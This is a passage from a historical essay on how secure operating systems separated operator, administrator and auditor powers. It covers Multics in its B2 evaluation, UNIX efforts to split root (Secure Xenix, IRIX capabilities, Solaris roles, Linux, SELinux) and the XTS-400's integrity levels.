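All these rules fail if one person can log in as two people. Clark and Wilson pointed out that a user can defeat separation of duty by telling someone else a password, and they wanted systems with high integrity requirements to use physical tokens rather than passwords. Nash and Poland noticed that overly rigid rules encourage people to borrow passwords when colleagues are away. They suggested letting a second authorised person repeat an earlier step and take responsibility for it, much as a second person might sign a form in place of a crossed-out signature. The original person could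 then perform a later step without breaking the rule.

### Formal models since 1989

Although Gligor recommended a formal model of the separation between roles, none was generally accepted in 1989. Vendors could describe the roles carefully and test the commands, but they had no agreed mathematical statement of what the separation should guarantee.

Research on role-based access control (RBAC) has supplied many of the missing terms. In RBAC, administrators assign permissions to roles and give people those permissions by making them members of the roles. Designers can then precisely limit who may belong to a role, when they may activate it and what they may do with it. For example, the rule "No auditor may also be a security administrator" becomes a constraint on two membership lists, which a program can check.

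Gligor returned to the subject in 1998 with Gavrila and Ferraiolo. Their paper, *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition*, defined many separation rules within a formal model of RBAC and showed how they relate to one another. This removed ambiguities in the informal definitions, under which two products could both offer "dynamic separation" while preventing quite different things. Ahn and Sandhu later developed a formal language for writing constraints on roles and used it to identify kinds of separation that the literature had missed.

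The standard RBAC model still lacks a history of who has done what to each object, which the downgrade example needs. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr showed that without this history, the model cannot express Nash and Poland's object-based rule. They proposed adding the history and a logic for specifying the order of events.

Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) note that some role-based models allow for an administrator who may not be fully trustworthy. This addresses the weakness in Gligor's hierarchy more directly than restrictions on ordinary users do, since a designer can limit which memberships a security administrator may change and exclude the auditor's. The system programmer is harder to constrain because limits on roles work only while the software that checks them is intact, and the system programmer can replace that software.

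## How did Multics limit its operator?

Multics was a time-sharing operating system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began developing in 1965 and that Honeywell later sold. A large installation could serve 300 to 400 users. In 1976 Honeywell added mandatory access control, which it called the Access Isolation Mechanism (AIM), for an Air Force computer centre in the Pentagon that handled data at several classification levels.

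The government began a formal evaluation of Multics in December 1982, and many people in the security community expected it to be straightforward. *B2 Security Evaluation*, Van Vleck's history based on participants' recollections, quotes Olin Sibert, a consultant to the evaluation team. Sibert recalls some effort to word the Orange Book so that Multics could pass at B2, but he counts control of administrative roles among the product's significant lapses.

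### An "all powerful" operator

In *A B2 Security Evaluation for Multics*, an internal Honeywell bulletin from February 1984, Margulies listed the evaluators' findings so far, including that the Multics operator was "all powerful". Margulies thought B2 described Multics best, but warned that its problems would leave it in division C if they were not corrected.

Operators did not have to give a name or password at the console except for admin mode, a state in which the console accepted administrative commands. Audit records could not identify the operator for anything done outside that mode.

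Operators could also change security restrictions. Multics stored files on volumes of one or more disks, and AIM limited the labels that a volume's contents could have. The operator's supposedly restricted command set included volume administration commands, which could change these limits. Operators did not need these commands for normal work.

The most serious weakness was probably the operator's control of the backup daemons, background programs that copied everyone's files to tape. They needed access to privileged parts of the system to do this, but they spent most of their time at an ordinary command prompt, where the operator had complete control over them. An operator with no right to read a Secret file could therefore use a daemon to read it. AIM would not prevent this, because the daemon was authorized to handle files at every level.

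The audit trail would also have been little help in investigating misuse by administrators. When an administrator installed a new version of the table that set a project's clearances, the system recorded who installed it but not what changed. For the table that held users' passwords and personal clearances, it recorded neither.

### Honeywell's planned repairs

*A B2 Security Evaluation for Multics* (Pozzo and Margulies, 1984), a July revision of the bulletin, gives Honeywell's formal response to the evaluators.

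Operators would have to log in, and Honeywell would move the password table from ring 4 to ring 1, a more protected part of the system where software could record changes to the table. Rings were nested levels of privilege that the hardware enforced. The core of Multics was in ring 0, and ordinary users' programs were usually in ring 4.

Honeywell planned to remove the command that changed the volumes' registration. This was the cleanest of the repairs because it required no password, log or warning.

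The backup processes needed more work because operators still had to run backups. Honeywell planned a limited subsystem that would accept only the commands needed for that job. It would also disable "quits", the interrupts that stop a running program, because an operator might otherwise have avoided the new restrictions by interrupting the backup program and returning to the general command prompt. Honeywell also promised that no daemon would wait at a Multics command prompt in future.

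For restoring files from backup tapes, the documentation would only warn that a highly secure site should not let operators run the retrieval programs. Pozzo and Margulies did not explain why, but Margulies had written in February that Honeywell should be able to show that a restored file always came back with its original label. He also noted that the evaluators, who were short of time, were paying little attention to the backup programs. If a file's label could change during retrieval, whoever ran the retrieval might be able to downgrade the file without using a downgrade command.

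Pozzo and Margulies estimated that the operator environment would take 16 person-weeks and auditing 23. Together these made up 39 of the 57 person-weeks that Honeywell set aside for correcting the system's functions. The whole B2 effort, including testing and documentation, came to 148. These figures were forecasts, and the one for auditing covered much more than administrators, because Multics had not been recording successful access to files either. Even so, four months of one person's time seems modest for removing powers that operators mostly did not need. Honeywell's marketing head in Phoenix told Van Vleck that the amount of work needed to record events had been an eye-opener.

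### What the evaluators accepted

Multics received its B2 rating in September 1985. The National Computer Security Center explained the rating in its *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Information Systems, Multics MR11.0* (June 1986), finding that Multics now met the B2 rule on separate operator and administrator functions.

Operators had to log in at designated operator consoles. Their login resembled an ordinary user's, but it did not give them a process of their own in which to run programs. It only identified them to the system control process, which carried out their commands. The Center reported that no operator command could change the security attributes of any protected object. If that was correct, this restriction closed the gap that the volume commands had left.

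Administrators could either log in as privileged users on normal terminals or use a system console after giving a special password. According to the Center, an "admin log" recorded everything typed or displayed on the operator's console, including a security administrator's work in admin mode. Each entry included the date and time, the request, its output, and either the user's name or the identifier of the communication line.

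The evidence for these restrictions is weaker than for the rest of the system. Honeywell wrote about 385 tests to cover every function of the trusted computing base that ordinary users could call, and the evaluators wrote about 145 of their own for some of the same functions. The Center concluded from the results that the security mechanisms behind these unprivileged functions worked as documented, but the results are little evidence of whether an operator could escape from the operator's commands. Sibert also told Van Vleck that the evaluators made many compromises and relied on promises of later work, especially on testing and documentation. Honeywell never did that work because the product was cancelled in the same month as the report.

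The repairs also left some backup processes with a great deal of power. The National Computer Security Center found that most of the system's privileged processes had essentially the same access, whether or not their jobs required it, and attributed this to history. The processes that backed up individual disk volumes were an exception and had no unnecessary privileges. But those that backed up the directory hierarchy, for which Honeywell had planned the limited subsystem, could read and write every user's files. The restrictions reduced what an operator could make such a process do, but anyone who got around them could still use the process's full access.

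### Overriding the labels

None of this prevented an administrator from overriding mandatory access control. Multics had seven privileges for doing so, and each switched off AIM's checks for one kind of operation. For example, one let a process ignore labels when opening files, and another did the same for directories. The Center accepted that some power of this kind was unavoidable.

According to Honeywell Bull's manual for administrators, *Multics System Administration Procedures* (1985, later revised), an administrator turned the privileges on with the `set_system_priv` command, did the work, and turned them off again. Honeywell Bull warned that forgetting to turn them off could cause serious security breaches. It also told administrators not to have the system look for commands in other people's private program libraries, which might contain a Trojan horse.

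To use the command, an administrator needed access to a particular gate, a controlled entry point into more privileged software. In February 1984 Margulies had complained that access to the privileges was all or nothing and proposed letting sites grant them one at a time. Honeywell's July plan did not include this change. According to the manual, access to a single gate still allows an administrator to turn on any of the seven privileges.

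The system logged each use of a privilege along with the name of the person responsible. If a security administrator turned on the privilege for files and copied a Secret report into a Confidential one, the copy would succeed, but the log would contain evidence of it. B2 did not require an independent auditor, however, and Honeywell Bull had the system security administrator review the admin log every day, even though that log included the same administrator's work in admin mode.

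Nobody could choose to leave events out of the admin log, but the entries were less secure once written. The National Computer Security Center noted that the log consisted of ordinary files, which access lists and rings protected against unauthorised changes. Honeywell Bull's recommended settings let the system control process write to those files, and a person in admin mode acted with that process's identity. An administrator could therefore presumably edit the record of their own session.

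Identifying that person could also take some work. Honeywell Bull's sample log entry for someone entering admin mode shows only the communication line, so a reviewer would have to find out who had signed on at that terminal.

### The roles in practice

Honeywell Bull divided administration into four areas: the system as a whole, projects, accounting and security. A site needed only a system administrator, who could delegate the other areas to trusted people but still had to know how to do the work in all of them. A small site could therefore run a B2 system with one person in charge of everything except the operator's work.

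Where a site did appoint separate people, the manual's recommended settings gave them these powers. The right-hand column refers to `send_admin_command`, which sent any command to the system control process to run.

| Group | Could it override labels? | Could it use `send_admin_command`? |
|---|---|---|
| System security administrators | Yes, with the override privileges | Yes |
| System administrators | Not with those privileges | Yes |
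| System maintenance staff | Indirectly, through another powerful gate | Yes |
| Operators | No | Only if the site allowed it |
| Ordinary users | No | No |

The access listed in the right-hand column undermines the seemingly reasonable separation in the middle column, which limits direct power over labels to a very small group. Honeywell Bull described admin mode as equivalent to full control of the system, and `send_admin_command` gave much the same control from an ordinary terminal. By default, all system administrators and maintenance staff had access to it. Elsewhere in the manual, Honeywell Bull advised sites to grant this access to named individuals for accountability, which would have been safer than granting it to whole groups.

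The standard installation also put system administrators and security administrators in the same project, the unit by which Multics usually granted access. Honeywell Bull suggested that a site might prefer to create a separate project for security administrators. Although Multics had a role called security administrator, Van Vleck lists defining such a role among the changes that B3 would have required.

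How much Multics limited its operators depended largely on how the site configured it. The system did not check an operator's right to use most operator commands, so operators were limited mainly by which commands existed. Control of the daemons was more precise, because each could have an access list with separate permissions to reply to it, interrupt it, and log it in or out. Honeywell Bull recommended that sites deny these permissions to operators who typed commands directly, and grant them only when an operator ran a prepared file of commands. Trusted staff would write those files, so an operator could start a backup but could not give the backup process any other instruction.

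The site had to turn this check on. Honeywell Bull warned in the manual that without it, an operator could take complete control of a privileged daemon by interrupting it and replying with commands, which is close to what the evaluators had objected to in 1984. The manual also includes a special name for operators who have not logged in, which suggests that a site could also leave the login requirement off. The B2 rating covered only systems with Honeywell's security fixes and the most secure configuration in the manual. A customer with the same software who did not turn these settings on could still have had an operator nearly as powerful as before.

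## How did UNIX vendors split up the superuser?

Honeywell could limit the Multics operator largely by removing commands, because Multics already spread administrative power over many gates and processes. UNIX vendors had to start from standard UNIX's single administrator account, called root or the superuser, which lets whoever uses it do anything on the machine. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the US government pressed the industry for UNIX systems that could pass at B2. The Linux kernel developer Theodore Ts'o (2025) recalls the slogan "B2 by '92" in *Government-Issue UNIX?*, a discussion on a UNIX history mailing list. To reach B2, vendors had to give the operator and the administrator different powers.

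### One account that passes every check

Each running program, or process, on a UNIX machine carries the identity of a user. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares that identity with the file's permissions, but it lets root through regardless. Other operations, such as setting the clock, have no permissions to compare, and the kernel checks only that the process is running as root. According to Xinuos' *Maintaining system security*, part of the manual for the commercial UNIX SCO OpenServer, most access decisions depend on one of these two tests.

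Glenn Faden of Sun Microsystems thought that other users having too little power was as much of a problem as root having too much. In Faden (1999), *RBAC in UNIX Administration*, he gives the example of someone who must become root to correct the system date, and so also gains the power to read every file and replace the kernel.

Programs can also have more privilege than they need. The UNIX setuid mechanism lets a program run with the identity of its owner instead of the person who started it. The command for changing a password uses setuid because only root may write to the password file. It should change only one user's entry, but the kernel lets it do anything root can do while it runs. Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995), in *A Domain and Type Enforcement UNIX Prototype*, called this a "weakest link" problem. A flaw in any privileged program, even the one that manages the printer, can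 expose the whole machine.

Giving operators and administrators separate commands would therefore have done little to serve the purpose of the B2 rule, because both sets would still have run as root. Daniel Faigin of the Aerospace Corporation called least privilege "contradictory to the typical Unix 'root' philosophy" in *C2 secure systems and the superuser* (Faigin, 1991).

Some vendors of lower-rated systems worked around root without dividing it in the kernel. Gould, a maker of minicomputers, removed setuid from its UTX/32S system. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Gould UTX 32S Release 1.0* (1986), users' programs instead sent requests to trusted servers that had the necessary privileges, so users never started a privileged program directly. This removes one way of attacking privileged code, but the servers still have to be correct.

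SCO OpenServer let sites keep one all-powerful superuser or use "subsystem authorizations" to give people particular administrative tasks. But Xinuos notes that under the two laxest security settings, ordinary users received most of these authorizations by default. To separate the roles meaningfully, a site had to choose stricter settings and then decide who needed which authorizations.

### Secure Xenix and Trusted XENIX

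Secure Xenix was IBM's attempt at a B2 system for the PC/AT, a desktop computer. Gary Luckenbaugh, its lead developer, worked on it from January 1984 until IBM handed it to the security company Trusted Information Systems in 1989 (Luckenbaugh, *Government-Issue UNIX?*, 2025). Gligor, later the main author of the 1989 guide, was a consultant on the project and had been Luckenbaugh's thesis adviser. *Design and Implementation of Secure Xenix* (Gligor, Chandersekaran and colleagues, 1987) presented it as an experimental system that removed UNIX's security deficiencies. Secure Xenix's security administrator, auditor and system programmer closely match roles in the 1989 guide, so some of the guide's advice probably came from what the team had found it could build.

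The system security administrator set the highest level for each user, each group and each terminal. At login, the system combined these limits:

maximum level of the session = the greatest level that exceeds none of the user's, the group's and the terminal's limits

For example, suppose a user cleared for Secret belongs to a Top Secret group and logs in at a terminal limited to Confidential. The session will be Confidential, and the user may ask for a lower level but not a higher one. The three limits give some protection against mistakes, because if the administrator accidentally raises that user to Top Secret, the session at this terminal will still be Confidential. They don't protect against a dishonest administrator, who controls all three.

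The system also recorded a fault when somebody logged in at a terminal whose maximum level was above their own. The designers reasoned that such a person was probably in a part of the building where they did not belong.

Only trusted processes could change the label of an existing file. Secure Xenix kept setuid but changed it so that nobody could alter an existing setuid program and a Trojan horse could not create a new one to steal its victim's identity. Borrowing an identity through setuid had no effect on mandatory access control. A Confidential process remained Confidential even when it ran a setuid program whose owner had a Secret clearance.

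The most powerful role was the trusted system programmer, who configured and generated the system in maintenance mode. The machine automatically disabled the programmer's functions when it left that mode. The security administrator then defined the users and their levels. After that, anyone with access to the power switch could start the machine normally.

In maintenance mode, the machine started from a diskette. In normal use, it could start only from the fixed disk, because the system programmer had installed a special hardware configuration that blocked the diskette drive at startup. Without this, a user could have started the machine from a diskette with an ordinary copy of Xenix and bypassed the labels.

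The designers did not have the machine check cryptographically that a maintenance diskette was genuine, because the system programmer could open the case and change the hardware anyway. A site that did not trust its system programmer would have to watch that person physically, even with cryptography. The argument is sound for the system programmer, but it also shows how much security depended on the case staying shut, and a PC/AT might sit in an ordinary office where other people could open it too.

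At each normal start, the machine checked the security label map, the label of each object, and whether any directory had a lower level than the one containing it. These checks could catch labels that a crash or a clumsy repair had left inconsistent, but a file that the system programmer had deliberately relabelled to match its directory would pass.

It is less clear how finely Secure Xenix divided root in the kernel. Some of the team presented it at a 1987 conference as UNIX without the superuser. But Luckenbaugh recalls that fine-grained privileges arrived only near the end of the project, and he thinks only in a variant for compartmented mode workstations, which display information from several security levels in separate windows. He says the team took the mechanism from a reference implementation at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that worked for the government. He was recalling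 events from more than 35 years earlier and was not certain. The two accounts are compatible, because a vendor can abolish the root login and give each administrative role its own restricted commands while some of the programs behind those commands still run with root's powers. The description of Secure Xenix's label rules includes trusted processes with root privileges that could change the levels of files, which fits this explanation.

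Luckenbaugh remembers dozens of evaluation rounds in which the evaluators rejected the team's work without saying clearly what they wanted, until IBM gave up and sold the system. In July 1989 Doug Gwyn of the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory wrote in *gov't certified "secure" Unix* (Gwyn, 1989) that Secure Xenix 1.1 was under evaluation for B2 and that the evaluation would probably not finish before mid-1990. Trusted Information Systems renamed the product Trusted XENIX and obtained the B2 rating in the early 1990s.

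### Other systems with and without a B2 target

AT&T's System V/MLS, an overlay that added mandatory access control and auditing to UNIX System V, had to enforce labels but did not have to separate its administrators. It received a B1 rating in October 1989, a year after the formal evaluation began. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report of American Telephone and Telegraph System V/MLS Release 1.1.2* (1989) covers the system requirement by requirement, but has no heading for trusted facility management. It does have one for the trusted path, which B1 did not require either. AT&T had provided a "trusted administrative interface" and special authorizations for some users, so the system was not necessarily run by one person with root. But the B1 rating gave buyers no assurance that an operator could not change a clearance.

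AT&T's UNIX business later developed System V Release 4.1 ES ("enhanced security") to meet B2, and Data General offered a B2 version of its DG/UX system. In the System V releases that followed 4.1 ES, an administrator could start a command through `tfadmin` (trusted facility administration), a program that looked up the administrator's role in a database and ran the command with only the privileges listed there.

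All this gave administrators more to learn. The security instructor Rik Farrow recalls in *Government-Issue UNIX?* (2025) that two servicemen brought a manual for AT&T's B-level UNIX to his class. It had 123 commands just for managing security, but he thought an administrator of an ordinary UNIX system could be effective with a couple of handfuls. Administrators who don't understand such a system may well give everyone every role to make it work.

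### How a program gets one privilege

A designer splits root in the kernel by replacing each test for root with a test for a particular privilege. For example, setting the clock and bypassing file permissions each require a separate privilege. Someone then has to decide which privileges each program receives, and whether this depends on who runs it.

A working group of POSIX, the effort to standardise UNIX interfaces, proposed a way to divide the superuser's powers in a draft called POSIX.1e. In *Security Features for System Sharing*, Casey Schaufler, the draft's last technical editor, describes how Silicon Graphics used it in its IRIX operating system. He counts about 40 separate exemptions from security policy, which the group called *capabilities* because another standard already used the word "privileges".

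Each process has three sets of capabilities. Those in the *effective* set are in force now. The process can move others from its *permitted* set into the effective set when it needs them, and the *inheritable* set limits what it can pass on when it starts another program. A program file may have three sets of its own. When a process runs the program, IRIX works out the new sets as follows, with *I*, *P* and *E* standing for inheritable, permitted and effective:

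- *I*new = *I*file ∩ *I*process
- *P*new = *P*file ∪ (*P*process ∩ *I*new)
- *E*new = *E*file ∩ *P*new

Suppose a site wants a backup program to be able to read every file, but only when an operator runs it. The site puts the capability to read any file in the program's inheritable and effective sets and leaves the program's permitted set empty. Operators have the capability in their own inheritable and permitted sets. When an operator runs the program, the capability passes through all three lines and takes effect. When an ordinary user runs it, all three lines give empty sets, and the program runs without special powers.

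For a program that everyone should be able to run, such as `ping`, which tests a network connection, the site would put the capability in the file's permitted set instead. The second line then grants it to any user. In both cases the program gets one power, whereas a setuid program owned by root would get all of them.

The formula leaves one gap for Trojan horses. If a program file has no capability sets, IRIX ordinarily leaves the process's sets unchanged. An operator with the capability to read any file who ran an unfamiliar game would then pass that capability to the game, which could move it into the effective set. IRIX has a flag that clears the sets instead. Administrators can also start with an empty default set and request capabilities only when they need them, which Schaufler describes as the usual arrangement.

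In Silicon Graphics' ordinary IRIX, a process could override a rule if it had the right capability or was running as root. This "augmented superuser" scheme kept old programs working but left root as powerful as before. In Trusted IRIX, as Schaufler describes it, only a capability allowed a process to override a rule. *Planning Your Trusted IRIX/CMW System* nevertheless describes both an "augmented superuser" and a "no superuser" environment for administrators, so buying Trusted IRIX may not have been enough to get rid of root. The manual lists separate accounts for a system administrator, an auditor, an operator, a site security officer and the superuser.

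Capabilities work best when a machine has a narrow job. Schaufler gives the example of a guard, a machine that inspects classified data and passes some of it to a less secret network. The inspection program needs only one special power, the power to downgrade information. No user may log in to the machine, and staff check the audit trail to confirm that nobody has tried. A bug in the inspection program could still release the wrong data, but it could not load new code into the kernel.

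### Logging in first and taking a role afterwards

Capabilities limit what a running program can do. A site also has to control who may start the program, and Sun's Solaris did this with roles. Faden described a prototype for both Solaris and Trusted Solaris, a version of Solaris with mandatory access control.

A Solaris role is a shared account that nobody can log in to directly. An administrator logs in under their own name and then assumes the role, typically with the `su` command. The system checks that someone has assigned them the role and that they can authenticate to it. The audit records keep the administrator's original identity. Assuming a role resembles the distinct, auditable action that the Orange Book required for a B3 security administrator. If a site makes root a role, someone who learns the shared root password cannot use it unless they also hold the role.

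Once in the role, the administrator worked in a shell, or command interpreter, that ran only the commands on the role's list. In Trusted Solaris, the role also had its own workspace on the screen, separate from the administrator's ordinary windows. Administrative files had labels reserved for roles, so a mistake in a file's ordinary permissions would not be enough to expose it.

The two versions ran the listed commands very differently. Trusted Solaris replaced all the superuser checks in the kernel with checks for separate privileges, so the list could give a command only the privileges it needed. Ordinary Solaris kept the checks for root, so a role that could mount a disk ran the mount command as root, and a flaw in that command could still give an attacker control of the whole machine. Faden acknowledged that dividing some of the superuser's powers among roles was not the same as restricting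 root.

Faden's sample configuration shows how a site might separate its administrators. The security administrator controls what the system audits, and the system administrator reads the results and manages disks and devices. The 1989 guide gave both auditing duties to one independent auditor. In Faden's example, the system administrator can read the audit trail, but the security administrator could presumably stop the system from recording a particular kind of event before causing one.

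The configuration marks the two roles as mutually exclusive but assigns both to a user called Fred. Static separation of duty should prevent this, while dynamic separation would let Fred use the roles one at a time. Faden thought dynamic restrictions were not very useful on a network, because single sign-on lets a role authenticated on one machine use its credentials on others. He reported that the prototype supported only static restrictions well.

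No authorization let an administrator override a mutual exclusion, but anyone authorized to create roles could edit the exclusion itself. Faden also thought that sites often needed a chief security officer who held every authorization and could grant each one to others. This is practical because a site might otherwise have nobody who could repair its configuration, but it also means that one dishonest officer could undo the separation for everyone.

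IBM's current UNIX divides administration among an information system security officer, a system administrator and a system officer, and some duties require two of them to work together, according to IBM's *Trusted AIX system management*. The 1989 guide had suggested a two-person rule only for system programmers.

### From a draft standard to Linux

The working group abandoned POSIX.1e after its seventeenth draft. Ts'o blames a lack of commercial demand. Vendors had implemented early drafts, but customers would not switch to another company's UNIX just because its `ping` no longer ran as root, so companies stopped paying engineers to attend the meetings and change their software.

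Buyers outside the military had some reason to want the features. *UNIX Security in a Supercomputing Environment* (1989) recommended that supercomputer sites apply least privilege better and borrow improvements from the secure versions of UNIX. Faigin predicted in 1991 that sales of division B systems would rise sharply once companies saw how well they could protect trade secrets, but this did not happen. Badger and colleagues suggested in 1995 that vendors had held back because of harder administration, incompatible applications and the cost of training users, an explanation that fits the 123 commands fairly well.

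Linux nevertheless adopted capabilities from the last draft and still has them. Ts'o considers them useful in some cases, such as giving a program the capability for raw network access instead of root. But he says experience has shown that managing large numbers of capabilities across a whole system is unworkable.

### When one privilege is as good as root

The main objection to splitting the superuser is that many of the separate privileges let their holder regain full control. Each of these Linux capabilities has a legitimate use, but generally allows this in an ordinary configuration.

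| Capability | Legitimate use | Why it can lead to full control |
|---|---|---|
| `CAP_SYS_MODULE` | Adding drivers to the running kernel | The added code runs inside the kernel, where the security checks take place |
| `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` | Repairing files regardless of their permissions | The holder can rewrite the files that decide who is an administrator |
| `CAP_SETUID` | Letting a login program start a session for a user | The holder can switch to the root user |
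| `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Finding faults in other users' programs | The holder can take control of a program that is running as root |
| `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Mounting disks and many unrelated administrative tasks | It covers so much that Ts'o calls it "pretty much as good as root" |

The trouble comes from defining a privilege by the operation it allows rather than by what someone can achieve with that operation. For example, someone who can write to the file where the system keeps its clearances can change a clearance, even though permission to write to a file sounds much less dangerous than permission to change clearances.

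Let *S* be the set of privileges that a role has, and *S*\* everything that a person can eventually obtain by using them. The role keeps an honest administrator within *S*, but a dishonest one can use those privileges to obtain the rest of *S*\*. If *S* contains `CAP_SYS_MODULE`, then *S*\* is normally everything, even if *S* is small. To know whether two roles are separate, an evaluator would have to work out *S*\* for each, which depends on how the site has set up its files and programs as well as on the kernel.

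Designers can reduce the problem by splitting the broadest privileges further, but this adds to the administrative burden that helped make the systems unpopular. Some powers are also hard to split. For example, anyone who can install any driver can put code in the kernel.

The objection shows that a short list of privileges will not stop a capable and malicious administrator. Privileges can still help contain mistakes and faulty code, because an operator who mistypes a command does not follow it by loading a kernel module.

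Splitting root gives partial protection against faulty code. Suppose an attacker finds a bug in `ping`. If the program runs as root, the attacker may take over the machine at once. If it has only the capability for raw network access, the attacker may be able to read or forge network traffic, which is serious, but cannot use the program to overwrite the password file. This benefit disappears if the flawed program has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, and Ts'o complains partly because this capability covers too many tasks. The value of splitting root therefore depends on how many programs can run with narrower privileges.

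### Rules that apply to root as well

A different approach keeps root but adds rules that root cannot bypass. *The IX Multilevel-Secure UNIX System* describes a research system, IX, with security labels that even the superuser could not subvert. *Type enforcement* applies the same idea without relying on levels of secrecy. It puts each process in a *domain* and gives each file a *type*. One table lists which domains may read, write or execute which types, and another lists which domains may affect each other's processes. The kernel refuses anything the tables do not allow.

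Badger and colleagues at Trusted Information Systems, the company that had taken over Secure Xenix, built a UNIX prototype on this principle. An administrator wrote the rules in a short specification, which the machine read at each boot. Every process, including those running as root, had to obey the rules. In the team's example for an engineering company, engineers, project staff and accountants each worked in a separate domain. The login program was authorized to start sessions in those domains and chose one after checking the user's identity. A process could enter a domain only by running one of the programs listed as that domain's entry points.

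Type enforcement deals with some of the cases in the table above because it limits a power to particular objects, whereas a capability on its own usually applies to the whole machine. For example, a backup program running as root can ignore ordinary file permissions, but it cannot change the file of clearances if its domain has no right to write to that file.

Its weak point is that anyone who can edit the specification and restart the machine can give any domain access to anything, so a site still has to decide who controls the rules. The team's tests showed that existing programs could run under the rules and that the example policy gave useful protection, but they did not cover whether a determined administrator could escape.

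SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, brought type enforcement to Linux. Its policy for multilevel security divides administration among three roles: a system administrator, who maintains the machine; a security administrator, who changes the SELinux policy; and an audit administrator, who manages the audit records. This division is close to the one Gligor recommended in 1989. In Red Hat's version, however, the system administrator also has the security administrator's rights by default. To separate the two roles, a site must disable the part of the policy that joins them.

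SELinux keeps administrator roles separate only while the kernel is enforcing its policy. Someone who can change the machine's startup settings can start Linux with SELinux turned off. Similarly, someone with a diskette could have started a PC/AT without Secure Xenix if the system programmer had not blocked the drive.

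## How did B3 and A1 systems control security administrators?

The designers of B3 and A1 systems usually started with a *security kernel*, a small core that makes the access decisions, and built the rest of the operating system on top of it. The kernel itself could then enforce the boundary between administrators and everyone else. UNIX vendors, by contrast, had to add restrictions to a kernel that already let root do anything.

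The clearest example is the XTS-400, which descends from Honeywell's SCOMP (an A1 system) through the XTS-200 and XTS-300 (both B3). BAE Systems' *Security Target, Version 1.22 for XTS-400, Version 6.4.U4* (2008) sets out the vendor's claims about the product, which evaluators checked under the Common Criteria. The XTS-400 therefore never had an Orange Book rating, and some of its details may not apply to its ancestors.

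### SCOMP, the earlier XTS systems and the VAX kernel

SCOMP received its A1 rating in 1984. The evaluators concluded in the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* that it satisfied every A1 requirement, and they noted its extensive auditing. A1 includes the B3 rules on administrators, so SCOMP must have met them, but the rating does not show how many administrator roles it had or which commands each role allowed. The B3 ratings that the XTS-200 earned in 1992 and the XTS-300 earned in 1994 do not show these details either.

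Digital designed its VAX security kernel for A1 but never sold it. The kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, software that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, explains that it could run several virtual machines at once while keeping the standard interfaces of Digital's VMS and ULTRIX-32 operating systems.

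Another way to deal with the superuser is to have the monitor isolate each virtual machine. The superuser of an ULTRIX system inside one can then have full control there without being able to change the kernel's labels, so nobody has to divide root into dozens of privileges. But this isolation doesn't limit whoever administers the kernel underneath.

### How integrity levels protect administrators' files

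The XTS-400 has three main roles: user, operator and administrator. It distinguishes them by *integrity level*, which indicates how much the system trusts a person, program or file not to corrupt others. There are eight levels. Ordinary users and their software work at level 3 or below, operators above that, and administrators higher still.

Every process and file has an integrity level as well as a secrecy label. If a process has level *I*p and a file has level *I*f, then, leaving categories aside:

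- the process may read or run the file only if *I*f ≥ *I*p;
- the process may write to the file only if *I*f = *I*p.

The first rule is the reverse of the one for secrecy, under which a process may read only at its own level or below.

The rule on writing protects the administrators' databases. The system keeps security data, such as users' clearances, at the administrator level, so neither a Trojan horse running at level 3 nor a process at the operator level can change it. Because integrity levels alone would let both read the data, the system also gives that database the highest secrecy label.

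The rule on reading protects administrators from other people's software because the system treats running a program as a form of reading. A process at the administrator level therefore cannot run a program stored at level 3. Gligor's guide called for administrators to run only trusted code, and on Multics this depended partly on administrators following the manual's advice about where the system looked for commands. The XTS-400 should refuse if an administrator tries to run an unfamiliar game from an administrative session.

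Operators sometimes need to change data in files that they cannot write to directly. For example, an operator may need to switch a tape drive from Confidential to Secret. The system provides trusted commands with the privileges to make specific changes, within limits that an administrator has set. This is safe only if the commands check their input correctly, because a flaw in a command could give the operator some of the administrator's power.

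The XTS-400 also has hardware rings like those of Multics, but they do not separate the roles, because administrators' commands and users' programs both run in the outermost ring. The separation depends on the integrity levels and the kernel's usual isolation of one process from another.

### A complete role change

Suppose an administrator is doing ordinary work on an XTS-400 and needs to raise an analyst's clearance from Confidential to Secret.

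Every login, including the administrator's, had to begin with Ctrl-Alt-SysRq at the console or the Break key at a serial terminal. The key brought up the Secure Server, a trusted program that asked for a user name and password. After checking them, the system reported the time and place of the last successful login and the number of failed attempts since. It then started a session at the administrator's default levels, which were those of an ordinary user. The system did not support logins across a network, so the administrator had to use a directly connected terminal.

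**Trusted path.** To change roles, the administrator presses the same key again. The system cuts off the running programs' access to the screen and displays the Secure Server's prompt.

**Request.** The administrator enters the `sl` command to ask for a new session level. Changing clearances requires both the highest integrity level and the highest secrecy level. The system checks that the person has permission to use `sl` and that the new level is within their clearance. An ordinary user's clearance stops below the operator level, so the same request from that user would fail. (BAE Systems elsewhere describes the integrity clearance as a minimum, but this is presumably a slip, because it would let any user become an administrator.)

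The system does not appear to ask for the password again when a user takes the administrator role. BAE Systems lists only two occasions for re-entering it during a session: changing one's own password and unlocking a screen. If an administrator walks away without locking the terminal, a passer-by could therefore take the administrator role until the system locks the session for inactivity. The B3 wording allows this because it requires a distinct action but not a second proof of identity.

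The system can record each use of `sl` in the audit log. Besides the usual details, each record includes the process's labels and privileges and the identity of the person who logged in, so the records distinguish between two administrators with separate accounts even after both have taken the role.

**Restricted commands.** The administrator now opens the database of users with `ua_edit` and changes the analyst's clearance. The system can record each request made in the editor as well as the opening of the editor itself. This improves on early Multics records, which omitted what an administrator had changed. The administrator cannot start an ordinary program while doing this, because the `run` command works only at integrity level 3 or below.

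To exit, the administrator uses `sl` to return to an ordinary level or logs out. The programs from earlier in the day have kept their original levels because the system does not let a process change its level. Once the session's level matches theirs again, the administrator can reconnect them to the screen with the `reattach` command.

The XTS-400's design avoided a problem with IRIX capabilities, which an operator could accidentally pass to an unfamiliar program. A Trojan horse already running when the administrator changed roles gained nothing from the change.

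A site can weaken the procedure through its default settings. If an administrator's default integrity level is the administrator level, that person enters the role at login and may stay in it all day. BAE Systems counts logging in as an explicit request for a role, so this setting still satisfies the requirement, but it loses much of the benefit of keeping routine work separate from administrative work.

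### What each role could do

An administrator can also do most of the operator's work, because many commands require at least the operator level. The session's secrecy level also matters, sometimes in unexpected ways.

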